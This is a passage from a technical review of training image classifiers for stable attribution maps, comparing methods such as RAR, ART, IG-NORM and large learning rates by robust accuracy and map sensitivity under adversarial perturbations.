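However, ROS can get worse under adversarial training even when the maps become more stable, because it divides the relative map change by the score change. Suppose an ordinary network has a relative map change of 4 and a score change of 2, which gives a ratio of 2. If adversarial training halves the map change to 2 but cuts the score change to 0.5, the ratio rises to 4. The numerator also divides each pixel's change by its original attribution, so a sparse map, with many attributions near zero, can get a high value from changes too small to see. The rise in ROS may therefore reflect steadier scores and sparser maps instead of less stable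 explanations.

The remedy is a small block inserted after the first convolutional or residual block. It blurs each feature map with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the original feature maps. The block is meant to suppress fine-grained fluctuations in the activations that would make the input gradient change rapidly. The network is otherwise trained with ordinary adversarial training.

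Smoothing lowered ROS relative to adversarial training for both attribution methods on all three datasets, with one possible exception, and left sparsity almost unchanged. Some of the improvements were tiny, such as 2.55 to 2.54 for saliency maps on CIFAR-10. The possible exception is IG on the same dataset, where ordinary adversarial training scored 4.25 and the paper lists the smoothed network at 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another, so it is unclear which network is more stable. Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly on the two datasets of small images, but on ImageNette it lowered clean accuracy from 70.8% to 66.6%, after adversarial training had already reduced it from 96.3%.

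In a study of 65 graduate students with computer vision experience, 58% chose the map from the smoothed network as the most comprehensible, 27% the one from plain adversarial training and 15% the one from ordinary training. Their average trust in the classification, on a five-point scale, was 2.02 with ordinary training, 3.08 with plain adversarial training and 3.14 with the smoothed network, so most of the gain in trust came from adversarial training itself.

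No one has shown that smoothing helps against a deliberate attack on the map. The paper tested stability to input changes with random Gaussian noise. Under this noise, adversarial training kept maps more similar than ordinary training did, and smoothing made them more similar still. Random noise is a much easier test than the 500-step searches in the Karlsruhe study. In that study, the attacker could still draw the square on 38% of images when the network was trained with CRC, which uses random perturbations.

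## Do predictions become more robust as a side effect?

Adversarial training, which aims to protect predictions, also makes attribution maps more stable. Training for stable attribution maps protects predictions less reliably. Several attribution-robust methods also resist attacks on the predicted label, but most of them train the classifier on attacked images, as adversarial training does. Among methods that compute the classification loss only on clean images, robust accuracy (the share of attacked images classified correctly) has ranged from over 80% to zero.

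### What completeness guarantees

Singh and colleagues derive a link between the two kinds of robustness from completeness. Let $A(x)$ be the map for the true class $y$, with the same baseline for every image. The baseline's score then cancels in the difference between two images:

$$|f_y(x)-f_y(\tilde x)| = \Big|\sum_i \big(A_i(x)-A_i(\tilde x)\big)\Big| \le \|A(x)-A(\tilde x)\|_1$$

If no perturbation within the budget can change the attributions by more than 2 in total, none can change the class score by more than 2.

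But the label depends on more than one score. Suppose the true class scores 6 and the runner-up 4. An attacker can change the label by raising the runner-up's score above 6 without altering the true-class map.

The inequality also requires a measure of size, but Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, Kendall's tau and top-$k$ intersection all ignore size. Suppose the runner-up's map is (2.5, 1, 0.5) and its baseline score is 0, so its score is 4. An attack that doubles every attribution to (5, 2, 1) raises the score to 8, which changes the label if the predicted class now scores less than 8. All four measures are still at their maximum for these two maps, so a loss based on direction or ranking does nothing to prevent this attack.

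Saliency maps don't satisfy completeness, so even a perfectly stable saliency map doesn't guarantee a stable prediction. For example, a linear score with a weight of 0.1 on each of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image has the same saliency map for every input, but an attacker who changes every value by 8/255 can change the score by 9.6.

RAR comes closer to a guarantee because it takes the 1-norm of attributions for the loss, which depends on every class score. A cross-entropy below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ means the correct class has a probability above one half. If the clean loss and the largest 1-norm within the budget add up to less than 0.69, no attack within that budget can change the predicted label. If the penalties of 10 to 20 that Chen and colleagues report after IG-NORM training on MNIST refer to single images, they are far too large to meet this condition.

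### Robust accuracy in the original papers

The table gives robust accuracy under PGD attacks. Its last two columns separate methods that compute the classification loss on clean images from methods that compute it on attacked ones.

| Dataset | Setup | Ordinary | Adversarial | Loss on clean images | Loss on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | RAR | 0.0% | 92.5% | IG-NORM 81.4% | IG-SUM-NORM 88.2%; CACR + WACR 89.5% |
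| MNIST | FAR | 12.1% | 92.7% | AAT 0.0% | AdvAAT 77.1%; ART 2.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | RAR | 0.0% | 73.0% | IG-NORM 66.0% | IG-SUM-NORM 70.3%; CACR + WACR 71.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | FAR | 11.0% | 69.9% | AAT 0.0% | AdvAAT 41.4%; ART 30.5% |
| Traffic signs | RAR | 21.1% | 83.2% | IG-NORM 75.2% | IG-SUM-NORM 77.1%; CACR + WACR 82.3% |
| Traffic signs | FAR | 14.7% | 66.7% | AAT 26.9% | AdvAAT 65.9% |
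| Traffic signs | ART | 19.9% | 87.5% | – | ART 84.7%; CACR + WACR 85.2% |
| Flower | RAR | 0.0% | 41.9% | IG-NORM 24.3% | IG-SUM-NORM 47.1%; CACR + WACR 51.5% |
| Flower | ART | 0.0% | 69.9% | – | ART 33.1%; CACR + WACR 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ART | 0.0% | 44.1% | – | ART 37.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | FAR | 0.0% | 43.9% | AAT 0.4% | AdvAAT 24.9% |
| SVHN | ART | 0.0% | 50.1% | – | ART 43.6% |
| Restricted ImageNet | FAR | 0.0% | 68.2% | AAT 0.0% | AdvAAT 61.1%; ART 67.7% |

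Adversarial training has the highest robust accuracy in every row except the two for Flower. On MNIST, for example, it reached 92.47% and IG-SUM-NORM 88.17%. On Flower, IG-SUM-NORM reached 47.06% and adversarial training 41.91%. Chen and colleagues cite this as a case where their method does better. Flower has 136 test images, so the lead is seven images. The two leads Sarkar and colleagues report on the same dataset are thirteen and six images.

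Stable attribution maps do not reliably indicate high robust accuracy. In the larger Flower setup, ART and adversarial training both kept about 80% of the top pixels under an attribution attack, but ART's robust accuracy was less than half that of adversarial training.

### Training the classifier on attacked images

IG-SUM-NORM, AdvAAT and the method of Sarkar and colleagues all train the classifier on images that an attacker chose partly to raise the classification loss. They are adversarial training with an added term for map stability, so their robust accuracy is weak evidence that stable maps make predictions more robust. In AdvAAT, the added term appears to reduce robustness. When Ivankay and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST, the maps became more stable but robust accuracy fell.

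ART also trains the classifier on attacked images, but its attack is designed to reduce the alignment between gradient and image instead of raising the classification loss. On CIFAR-10, ART's robust accuracy was 37.58%, against 44.07% for adversarial training. When Singh and colleagues used an attack designed to do both, robust accuracy rose to 52.3%, eight points above adversarial training. The resulting maps were much less stable than ART's but somewhat more stable than those from adversarial training. This is the best evidence in these papers that adding an attribution term to adversarial training can make predictions more robust, although it comes from one dataset.

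Their comparison of objectives is less encouraging. Penalizing the change in the gradient gave slightly more stable maps than adversarial training did, but robust accuracy was only 15.2%. Bringing the gradient closer to the image gave 16.6% with Euclidean distance and 36.0% with cosine distance.

A network can appear robust only because its gradients are a poor guide for finding attacks. In that case, an attack that runs longer or doesn't rely on the network's gradients often lowers accuracy further. Singh and colleagues checked ART for this problem. Extending PGD from 40 steps to 500 lowered robust accuracy only from 37.58% to 37.18%. SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, was weaker than PGD, with accuracy at 44.7% on 1,000 images. ART's accuracy was 72.7% against perturbations made for an adversarially trained network. None of these results suggests that ART appeared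 robust only because its gradients were uninformative.

ART did better than adversarial training against some attacks that neither had trained on. Against an attack that limited the perturbation's Euclidean length to 1.0, rather than the change in each pixel, ART kept 39.65% accuracy and adversarial training 29.68%. Against an attack that rotates and shifts the image, ART kept 11.1% and adversarial training 6.8%. The two were about equal for per-pixel budgets below 4/255. Part of adversarial training's lead at 8/255 may therefore come from training on that kind of attack at that strength.

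They also tested CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. Average accuracy across the 15 was 75.1% for ordinary training, 79.9% for adversarial training and 82.3% for ART. ART beat adversarial training on every kind except altered contrast. But ART was also 2.5 points more accurate on clean images, and both networks lost between seven and eight points on corrupted ones, so ART's lead reflects higher accuracy to begin with, not greater resistance to corruption. Ordinary training lost 20 points on average, but it did much better than ART on fog (91.6% against 71.0%) and contrast (87.6% against 56.7%).

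### Keeping the classification loss on clean images

IG-NORM and AAT are better tests of a side effect because neither trains the network to classify attacked images correctly. Their results conflict. IG-NORM's accuracy on attacked images reached 81.43% on MNIST and 24.26% on Flower, where ordinary training scored zero. AAT stayed below 0.5% on four of five datasets, but on the fifth, traffic signs, it scored 12 points higher than ordinary training.

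On MNIST, AAT and AdvAAT produced almost equally stable maps, but AAT's robust accuracy was 0.0% and AdvAAT's was 77.1%. Across the seven weight initialization schemes, AAT scored 4% to 9% and adversarial training 89% to 94%. Ivankay and colleagues conclude that robust predictions make attributions more robust, but the reverse holds only to a limited extent.

Completeness helps explain why IG-NORM and AAT differ. IG-NORM's penalty limits the change in the loss, so it directly counters attacks that raise the loss, and its robust accuracy is only partly a side effect. AAT's Pearson loss can stay at zero while the class score doubles. AAT also trains only on perturbations that keep the label, and Hahnemann and colleagues found that training this way with Grad-CAM penalties also leaves predictions weak against attack.

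IG-NORM's result has been hard to reproduce. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, trained it on a different small MNIST network and measured a robust accuracy of 0.5% at the usual budget of 0.3 and 41% at a budget of 0.2. Their attack used 200 PGD steps instead of the original 100, but this probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because IG-SUM-NORM scored 88.0% in their test, almost the same as in the original. IG-NORM is sensitive to its starting weights and settings, so the difference may come from training.

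### Penalising change in the maps of two classes

Boopathy and colleagues address the problem that a stable map for the true class doesn't stop a wrong class from overtaking it. Let $y'$ be the wrong label that the attacker wants, and let $I(x,c)$ be the map for class $c$. They measure the change in both maps:

$$D = \tfrac12\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(\tilde x,y)\|_1 + \|I(x,y')-I(\tilde x,y')\|_1\Big)$$

If the attack succeeds, the wrong class scores at least as high as the true one on $\tilde x$. The fall in the true class's score and the rise in the wrong one's must then add up to at least the original gap between them. By completeness, neither score can change by more than the 1-norm of the change in its map. Therefore

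$$D \ge \tfrac12\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

With scores of 6 and 4, every attack that changes the label has a $D$ of at least 1, however large its budget. Training that keeps $D$ below 1 for every perturbation within the budget would prevent this change.

A defender doesn't know which wrong label the attacker wants, so the training penalty includes every wrong class, weighted by its probability on the attacked image. Boopathy and colleagues add 0.01 times this penalty to the classification loss on the clean image. Their method Int searches for the perturbation that changes the maps most, while Int2 uses the one that raises the classification loss most. They use class activation maps, which take less computation than IG and also satisfy completeness.

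The table gives robust accuracy on 200 test images. Networks trained with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | MNIST, budget 0.3 | MNIST, budget 0.4 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial | 89.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% |
| Penalty on the true class's map only | 12.5% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Int | 79.0% | 14.0% | 27.0% |
| Int2 | 84.5% | 38.5% | 29.0% |
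| Int2 with adversarial loss | 84.0% | 62.0% | 33.5% |

Penalizing the true class alone barely helped, as the theory would predict. With the wrong classes included, Int came within ten points of adversarial training on MNIST at the training budget, and it did better against attacks that exceeded that budget. Robust accuracy fell as the attacker's budget and number of steps grew, which is some evidence that the gradients weren't misleading the attacker. On a small CIFAR-10 network, Int also roughly matched adversarial training against five kinds of attack not used in training either, such as simulated snow and altered JPEG compression.

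The larger CIFAR-10 network gives weaker support for the claim that Int beats adversarial training. Adversarial training scored only 17% there, while Singh and colleagues and Ivankay and colleagues both measured about 44% at the same or nearly the same budget. The ordinary network also classified only 76.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.3% for Singh and colleagues' network. Int therefore looks better than it would against a well-trained baseline. Sampling error on the 200 images is about six points in either direction.

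These experiments show that a penalty on maps can protect predictions without a classification loss on attacked images, but not that every form of map stability will do so. Class activation values add up to the class score, so a network can't satisfy this penalty without keeping its class scores stable. In that respect Int2 resembles TRADES, which penalises changes in the output directly.

### Aligned gradients and the decision boundary

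ART makes the gradient resemble the image, and alignment of this kind has its own connection to robust predictions. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, compare alignment with an image's distance from the decision boundary, which is the length of the smallest change that alters the label. For a linear classifier with the score $w\cdot x$ and its boundary at zero, both equal

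$$\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_2}$$

because $w$ is the gradient. If $w=(3,4)$ and $x=(2,1)$, for example, the alignment and the distance are both $10/5 = 2$.

A constant in the score can make the alignment differ from the distance to the decision boundary. Changing the score to $w\cdot x - 9$ leaves the gradient and the alignment unchanged, but reduces the distance to 0.2. Each linear piece of a ReLU network has its own constant, so the network's gradient can align well with an image that lies very close to the boundary. Etmann and colleagues found in experiments that the connection between robustness and alignment grows stronger as the network becomes more linear.

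Their main claim, that robust networks have aligned gradients, doesn't establish that aligning the gradients makes a network robust. ART's results can't settle this because ART also trains on attacked images. In tests by Ivankay and colleagues, its results ranged from 2.6% on MNIST to 67.7% on Restricted ImageNet. They write ART's objective with the classification loss on clean images, which the original algorithm doesn't do. If they also trained it that way, that could explain the low result on MNIST, but the high result on Restricted ImageNet would then be surprising.

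Other methods align gradients without ART's attack. JARN trains a network's gradients to look like natural images. Singh and colleagues list its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 15.5%, compared with 37.7% for ART and 41.4% for CURE, which penalizes the curvature of the loss. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2023) tested the question more directly. Ganz and colleagues trained classifiers to have gradients aligned with human perception, without adversarial training, and found them significantly more robust than ordinary classifiers. Robustness also increased with better alignment. Alignment can therefore help by itself, but JARN's low score suggests that how much it helps depends heavily on what the gradients are aligned to and how training enforces it.

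### Combining both goals in newer networks

More recent work trains for robust predictions and stable maps together. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, use a ResNet-50 on photographs from eight sources, including camera traps. Their method, EGAT, adds several terms to the clean classification loss. The adversarial term is

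$$L_{adv} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^{adv})\big) + 0.2\,\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x^{adv})\|_2$$

where $x^{adv}$ is an image attacked to raise the classification loss, $f$ gives the class probabilities and $\Phi$ is the Grad-CAM map. The first part keeps the output steady and the second keeps the map steady. An explanation-guided term pulls the map towards a greyscale copy of the image, much as ART does with the gradient. A final set of terms trains on blends of two images and favours concise maps.

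Under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.02, EGAT's robust accuracy ranged from 42% to 98% across the eight sources, compared with 4% to 39% for ordinary training. IG-NORM, one of the baselines, improved on ordinary training for only two sources and was slightly worse on the other six. This is further reason to doubt that IG-NORM protects predictions outside the original experiments.

In the ablations, most of EGAT's gain in robust accuracy came from the adversarial term. On Location 46, a set of camera-trap photographs, removing that term cut robust accuracy from 42.4% to 4.4%, close to the 3.6% from ordinary training. Removing the explanation-guided term, which pulls the maps towards the greyscale image, barely changed robust accuracy on Location 46 (42.8%) and raised it on Location 100 from 55.3% to 62.4%.

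The experiments don't test the two parts of the adversarial term separately, so they can't show whether keeping the Grad-CAM map steady contributed anything. The output part closely resembles the TRADES penalty and might account for the whole gain. The comparison includes neither TRADES nor standard PGD adversarial training, and including them would have helped settle this.

The paper also offers a theoretical argument for stable explanations. In simplified form, it bounds the change in the output under a perturbation $\delta$ by

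$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)| \le \|\nabla f(x)\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2 + \frac{\kappa}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$$

where $\kappa$ limits how fast the gradient can change. A more stable gradient lowers $\kappa$ and shrinks the second term, but the first depends on the gradient's size. For the linear score with 3,072 weights of 0.1, $\kappa$ is zero and the first term still allows the whole shift of 9.6. The bound also concerns the input gradient, whereas EGAT penalises changes in Grad-CAM, which can stay steady while the input gradient changes.

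## Does stability trained for one attribution method carry over to others?

Attribution-robust training targets a particular attribution method, but the network's users may prefer a different one. RAR targets the integrated gradients (IG) of the loss and ART targets the input gradient, while a hospital using the classifier might explain its predictions with Grad-CAM or LIME. In experiments, stability has usually carried over between methods that rely on the input gradient, though to very different degrees. It has often not carried over to maps made from a transformer's attention weights.

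### What the mathematics predicts

Suppose the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, so that moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the gradient by at most $Ld$. With a black baseline, IG multiplies each pixel's value by its averaged gradient:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = x \odot \bar g(x), \qquad \bar g(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla f(\alpha x)\,d\alpha$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. A perturbation $\delta$ changes both factors:

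$$\mathrm{IG}(x+\delta)-\mathrm{IG}(x) = x\odot\big[\bar g(x+\delta)-\bar g(x)\big] + \delta\odot\bar g(x+\delta)$$

The paths to the clean and altered images start together at black and drift apart. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, they are $\alpha\|\delta\|$ apart, so the gradients there differ by at most $L\alpha\|\delta\|$. The average of $\alpha$ over the path is one half, which gives

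$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x+\delta)-\mathrm{IG}(x)\|_2 \le \tfrac{L}{2}\,\|x\|_\infty\|\delta\|_2 + \|\bar g(x+\delta)\|_\infty\|\delta\|_2$$

where $\|x\|_\infty$ is the largest pixel value and $\|\bar g\|_\infty$ the largest averaged gradient. Steady gradients therefore imply steady IG maps, provided that $L$ holds along the whole path from black to the image. Training controls gradients only near the training images.

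A made-up function shows what can go wrong on the rest of the path:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + c(x)\,|x_1-x_2|$$

Let $c$ be 1 wherever $x_1+x_2$ is below 1, and let it fall quickly to 0 above that. The gradient is $(1,1)$ everywhere near the input $(1,1)$, so no small attack can alter the saliency map. Closer to the baseline, the gradient is $(2,0)$ on one side of the diagonal and $(0,2)$ on the other, so the IG map changes from about $(1.5, 0.5)$ at the input $(1.01, 0.99)$ to about $(0.5, 1.5)$ at $(0.99, 1.01)$. Wang and colleagues draw a small ReLU network with the same problem, where two neighbouring inputs lie on opposite sides of a ridge.

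Steady IG maps don't imply steady gradients either. Take

$$f(x) = x + \frac{0.5\sin(100x)}{100}$$

whose gradient is $1 + 0.5\cos(100x)$. Moving $x$ from 1.005 to 1.037 cuts the gradient from 1.5 to 0.5. With a baseline of 0, the IG score equals $f(x)$, which rises by only 3%, because the average over the path smooths out the ripples. If a second feature with the value 2 adds its own value to the score, the saliency map ranks the original feature ahead before the change (1.5 against 1) and behind after it (0.5 against 1). The IG map ranks the second feature ahead throughout.

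It is safer to assume that stability carries over to input×gradient, which multiplies the plain gradient by the pixel values. The same derivation applies with $L$ in place of $L/2$, and $L$ has to hold only near the image, where it can be partly controlled through training.

SmoothGrad gets some stability from averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image. Wang and colleagues prove that if the score never exceeds $F$ in absolute value and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the map changes at a rate of at most $2F/\sigma^2$ for any network. This bound is of little use at the usual perturbation budgets. Any two such maps differ by at most about $1.6F/\sigma$ anyway, so the theorem gives a tighter limit only for perturbations shorter than $0.8\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.15$ on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, that length is 0.12, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows 1.7. SmoothGrad does better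 in practice than the bound suggests. On ordinarily trained networks, Wang and colleagues found it more robust than saliency maps and IG on most measures, and Joo and colleagues found that it resisted their attack.

### ART on three kinds of map

Singh and colleagues attacked the plain-gradient and GradSHAP maps of ART's CIFAR-10 network, as well as its IG maps. GradSHAP averages gradients at random points between the image and randomly chosen baselines, multiplying them by the image's distance from the baseline. Each cell gives the top-100 intersection, followed by Kendall's tau.

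| Training | IG | Plain gradient | GradSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.3%, 0.49 | 13.7%, 0.10 | 4.5%, 0.17 |
| Adversarial | 69.0%, 0.72 | 54.8%, 0.54 | 45.1%, 0.60 |
| ART | 92.9%, 0.92 | 76.1%, 0.70 | 48.3%, 0.62 |

ART beats ordinary training by a wide margin on all three attribution methods. Its lead over adversarial training is 24 points for IG, 21 for plain gradients and only 3 for GradSHAP. Someone who planned to use GradSHAP would therefore get nearly all of the benefit from adversarial training.

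The weak GradSHAP result fits the theory, since GradSHAP's random baselines create paths through regions where ART doesn't affect the gradients. The randomness itself could also explain the result. Two runs on the same unaltered image can give different top 100 pixels, and the published table doesn't include a score without an attack, which would show how much they differ.

ART's loss uses only plain gradients, but its IG maps are more stable than its plain gradient maps. IG is also more stable than plain gradients under ordinary and adversarial training, so the difference isn't specific to ART.

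### Penalties on curvature, and attacks that transfer

Wang and colleagues compared saliency maps, IG and SmoothGrad on a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, using 500 images and pixel budgets from 2 to 16 out of 255. Their training method, Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), penalises the largest eigenvalue of an approximate Hessian of the loss, roughly the fastest rate at which the loss gradient can change near the image. They reasoned that steadying the gradient should be enough to steady the other maps, since they consist of gradients.

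SSR beat ordinary training on nearly every measure for all three kinds of map, and roughly matched adversarial training. IG-NORM did best, so a penalty on IG also protected saliency maps and SmoothGrad. This result is consistent with the sine example, because RAR's penalty applies to gradients near the clean image, the region a saliency map describes.

Attacks also carry over between attribution methods. On 200 ImageNet photographs and an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, perturbations designed only for saliency maps also changed the IG maps, and changed them more than they changed the SmoothGrad maps. An attacker can therefore disrupt IG with less computation by targeting saliency maps, which need one gradient where IG needs dozens. Wang and colleagues argue that attacks transfer less easily on a smoother network, but their experiment supports this only indirectly because it smoothed the attribution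 method rather than the network.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. In the version that Joo and colleagues used, each unit divides its share of the score among the units feeding it, in proportion to their positive contributions. If two units contribute 3 and 1, they get three quarters and one quarter of that share. LRP never differentiates the nonlinearity. When a ReLU unit switches on, its contribution grows from zero, whereas its effect on the gradient appears all at once.

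Joo and colleagues applied their cosine and 2-norm penalties only to the plain gradient and tuned each method for stable gradient maps, so their LRP results are a fair test of whether stability carries over. The table shows scores from their image-rebuilding test (in per cent, higher is better) before and after a targeted attack on a small three-layer network for CIFAR-10.

| Training | Plain gradient | Input×gradient | LRP |
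|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.5 → 29.1 | 43.1 → 37.4 | 56.6 → 48.4 |
| ART | 37.9 → 34.0 | 47.2 → 44.6 | 59.1 → 55.1 |
| Hessian penalty | 37.6 → 31.7 | 45.8 → 41.6 | 59.2 → 56.3 |
| 2-norm penalty | 41.1 → 33.4 | 48.2 → 42.3 | 59.9 → 56.5 |
| 2-norm and cosine penalties | 43.3 → 35.8 | 50.5 → 44.8 | 60.3 → 57.1 |

Every method in the table helped LRP. With both penalties, the attack cost the LRP map 3.2 points, compared with 8.2 after ordinary training.

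Oddly, the same network's gradient map lost slightly more to the attack than the ordinary network's did (7.5 points against 6.4), and finished higher only because it started higher. ART's plain gradient and input×gradient maps lost the least, so ART arguably resisted the attack better on this network. On a ResNet-18, which Joo and colleagues considered too computationally demanding for ART, the two penalties cut the gradient map's loss from 9.1 points to 4.5.

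The cosine term was less useful for LRP than for gradients. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, adding it to the 2-norm penalty clearly helped plain gradients but lowered the attacked score for LRP from 70.3% to 69.7%. On ImageNet-100, it raised the LRP score from 40.8% to 43.3%.

Tests with random noise can also miss LRP's vulnerability to deliberate attacks. On ImageNet-100, an ordinary network's LRP maps had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with their originals under noise of up to 16/255, compared with 0.79 for gradient maps. But a deliberate attack of up to 2/255 cut the LRP score from 50.1% to 35.3%, a bigger drop than for gradient maps.

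### A larger learning rate instead of a penalty

In May 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues ran the broadest test of transfer, with eleven attribution methods. They raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, until training is close to breaking down, rather than adding a penalty.

Suppose the loss depends on a single weight $w$ as $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. An update with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $w$ with $(1-\eta\lambda)w$, which is closer to the minimum only if $\lambda < 2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.005, training can converge to a minimum with curvature below 400. With a rate of 0.5, the limit is 4, and updates move the weight away from any sharper minimum. Mehrpanah and colleagues used these two rates for their ResNet50.

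This is curvature with respect to the weights, and attribution maps depend on curvature with respect to the input. The two are related because the first layer multiplies weights by pixels. Let $W$ be that layer's weights and $a$ the gradient of a class score $z$ with respect to the products. The gradient with respect to the weights then has length $\|a\|\|x\|$, and the gradient with respect to the input has length at most $\|W\|\|a\|$, so

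$$\|\nabla_x z\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W z\|$$

Small weight gradients imply small input gradients, unless the weights are large compared with the image. Mehrpanah and colleagues extend this to all layers and conclude that, on average, a larger learning rate lowers the input curvature of the loss. They assume that training has nearly converged and that the ratio $\|x\|^2/\|W\|^2$, combined across layers, doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. They checked the second assumption on a three-layer network trained on MNIST, where the ratio rose.

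The argument relies on shrinking the input gradient of the scores. Joo and colleagues had already shown that shrinking a gradient does not necessarily make its direction more stable, so the evidence for stable maps comes from the experiments.

Those experiments measured changes in the map's direction. Sensitivity here is the largest distance the attack found between the clean and attacked maps, after rescaling both to length 1. It ranges from 0 (no change) to 2 (complete reversal). A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The table shows results for plain gradients on ImageNette, with a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Each cell gives accuracy, then sensitivity.

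| Training | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 77%, 0.61 | 67%, 0.11 | One forward and one backward pass per step |
| Smooth nonlinearity from the start | 75%, 0.10 | 63%, 0.07 | As ordinary |
| Smooth nonlinearity swapped in afterwards | 10%, 0.00 | 59%, 0.06 | As ordinary |
| Penalty on gradient size | 84%, 0.11 | 74%, 0.08 | About four times as long |
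| Adversarial | 78%, 0.21 | 68%, 0.08 | Two forward and two backward passes |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79%, 0.30 | 66%, 0.10 | Two forward and two backward passes |
| Large learning rate | 83%, 0.10 | 73%, 0.07 | As ordinary |

Sharpness-aware minimisation perturbs the weights during training, whereas adversarial training perturbs the image. The ResNet50 with a sensitivity of 0.00 is useless because its 10% accuracy on ten classes is no better than chance.

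A single large learning rate made the transformer's training unstable. Mehrpanah and colleagues trace this to the final classification layer, so they used a learning rate of 0.01 for that layer and 0.1 for the rest of the network. They also replaced the transformer's usual GELU nonlinearity with ReLU, except in the two rows that test smooth nonlinearities.

The large learning rate gives nearly the best accuracy with no extra computation per step, but the comparison overstates its advantage. The adversarial training used a budget of only 0.0001 on the ResNet50, over 300 times smaller than the usual 8/255. The experiments don't include RAR, ART or FAR's methods. The ordinary network's accuracy of 77% is also low, partly because training stopped at a fixed loss and partly because it used a small learning rate, 0.005, chosen so that the competing methods wouldn't diverge. *Training for Trustworthy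 Saliency Maps* reports 96.3% for ordinary training on the same dataset.

A more cautious reading is that a poorly chosen learning rate can make an ordinary network's maps look fragile. Any comparison between defended and undefended networks trained at different learning rates is then suspect. This objection doesn't apply to ART's CIFAR-10 result, because Singh and colleagues used the same settings for ART and ordinary training.

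### Does the learning rate steady every gradient-based map?

On the ImageNette ResNet50, the training made all six attribution methods that Mehrpanah and colleagues tried more stable. Results on the smaller datasets are less consistent. The table gives average sensitivity over 500 images, first for the small learning rate and then for the large one. STL10 is a set of 96 × 96 photographs with few training examples, and ViT-Tiny is a small vision transformer.

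| Map | ImageNette, ResNet50 | STL10, ResNet34 | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.61 → 0.10 | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.35 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.15 |
| Input×gradient | 0.12 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.17 | 0.35 → 0.23 | 0.30 → 0.16 |
| IG | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.15 → 0.09 | 0.11 → 0.14 | 0.10 → 0.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 → 0.05 | 0.09 → 0.07 | 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.14 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.06 → 0.13 | 0.08 → 0.08 |
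| Guided backpropagation | 0.03 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.12 | 0.16 → 0.05 | 0.21 → 0.15 |

Input×gradient follows the plain gradient closely, as the derivation predicts, but IG does not. On CIFAR-10, IG's sensitivity rose for both networks while the plain gradient's fell. DeepLIFT, which also compares the image with a baseline, got worse on the ResNet18 too. Both methods depend on what the network does far from the image, so the path problem is a plausible cause, although nobody has checked.

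Sharpness-aware minimisation halved the sensitivity of plain gradients on the ImageNette ResNet50 but raised that of IG from 0.10 to 0.16. For a ViT-Tiny on STL10 with the large learning rate, IG, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT all became less stable. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to transformers failing to converge reliably on so little data.

The attack may also have been too weak to find the worst perturbations. In a separate test with random perturbations, the large-learning-rate ResNet50 had a sensitivity of 0.15 for plain gradients and 0.17 for input×gradient, compared with 0.10 and 0.04 under attack. The highest sensitivity over a set of perturbations can't be lower than the average over the same set, so either the random perturbations were larger or the attack missed much worse ones.

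The attack ran for only ten steps and allowed only small perturbations, of length 1 at most, on images standardised to a length of about 390. Changing every pixel by 8/255 would give a perturbation of length roughly 50. The drop from 0.61 to 0.10 is therefore weak evidence about the kind of attack used on RAR and ART. The large learning rate also helped plain gradients in the random test, but the drop was smaller, from 0.23 to 0.15.

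### Attention maps follow a different rule

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches (196 for ViT-B/16). Each layer computes a score between every patch and every other patch, and a softmax turns each patch's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much information the patch receives from the others. Many people display the weights as an explanation, even though they aren't derivatives.

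Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the stability of these maps depends on their entropy, which is highest when all the weights are equal and zero when one patch has all the weight. With two patches and no limit on entropy, an attack could move the weights from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, a distance of 1.41. If neither weight could exceed 0.6, the largest possible move would be from $(0.6,0.4)$ to $(0.4,0.6)$, a distance of 0.28. If the weights always had to be equal, the map could not change.

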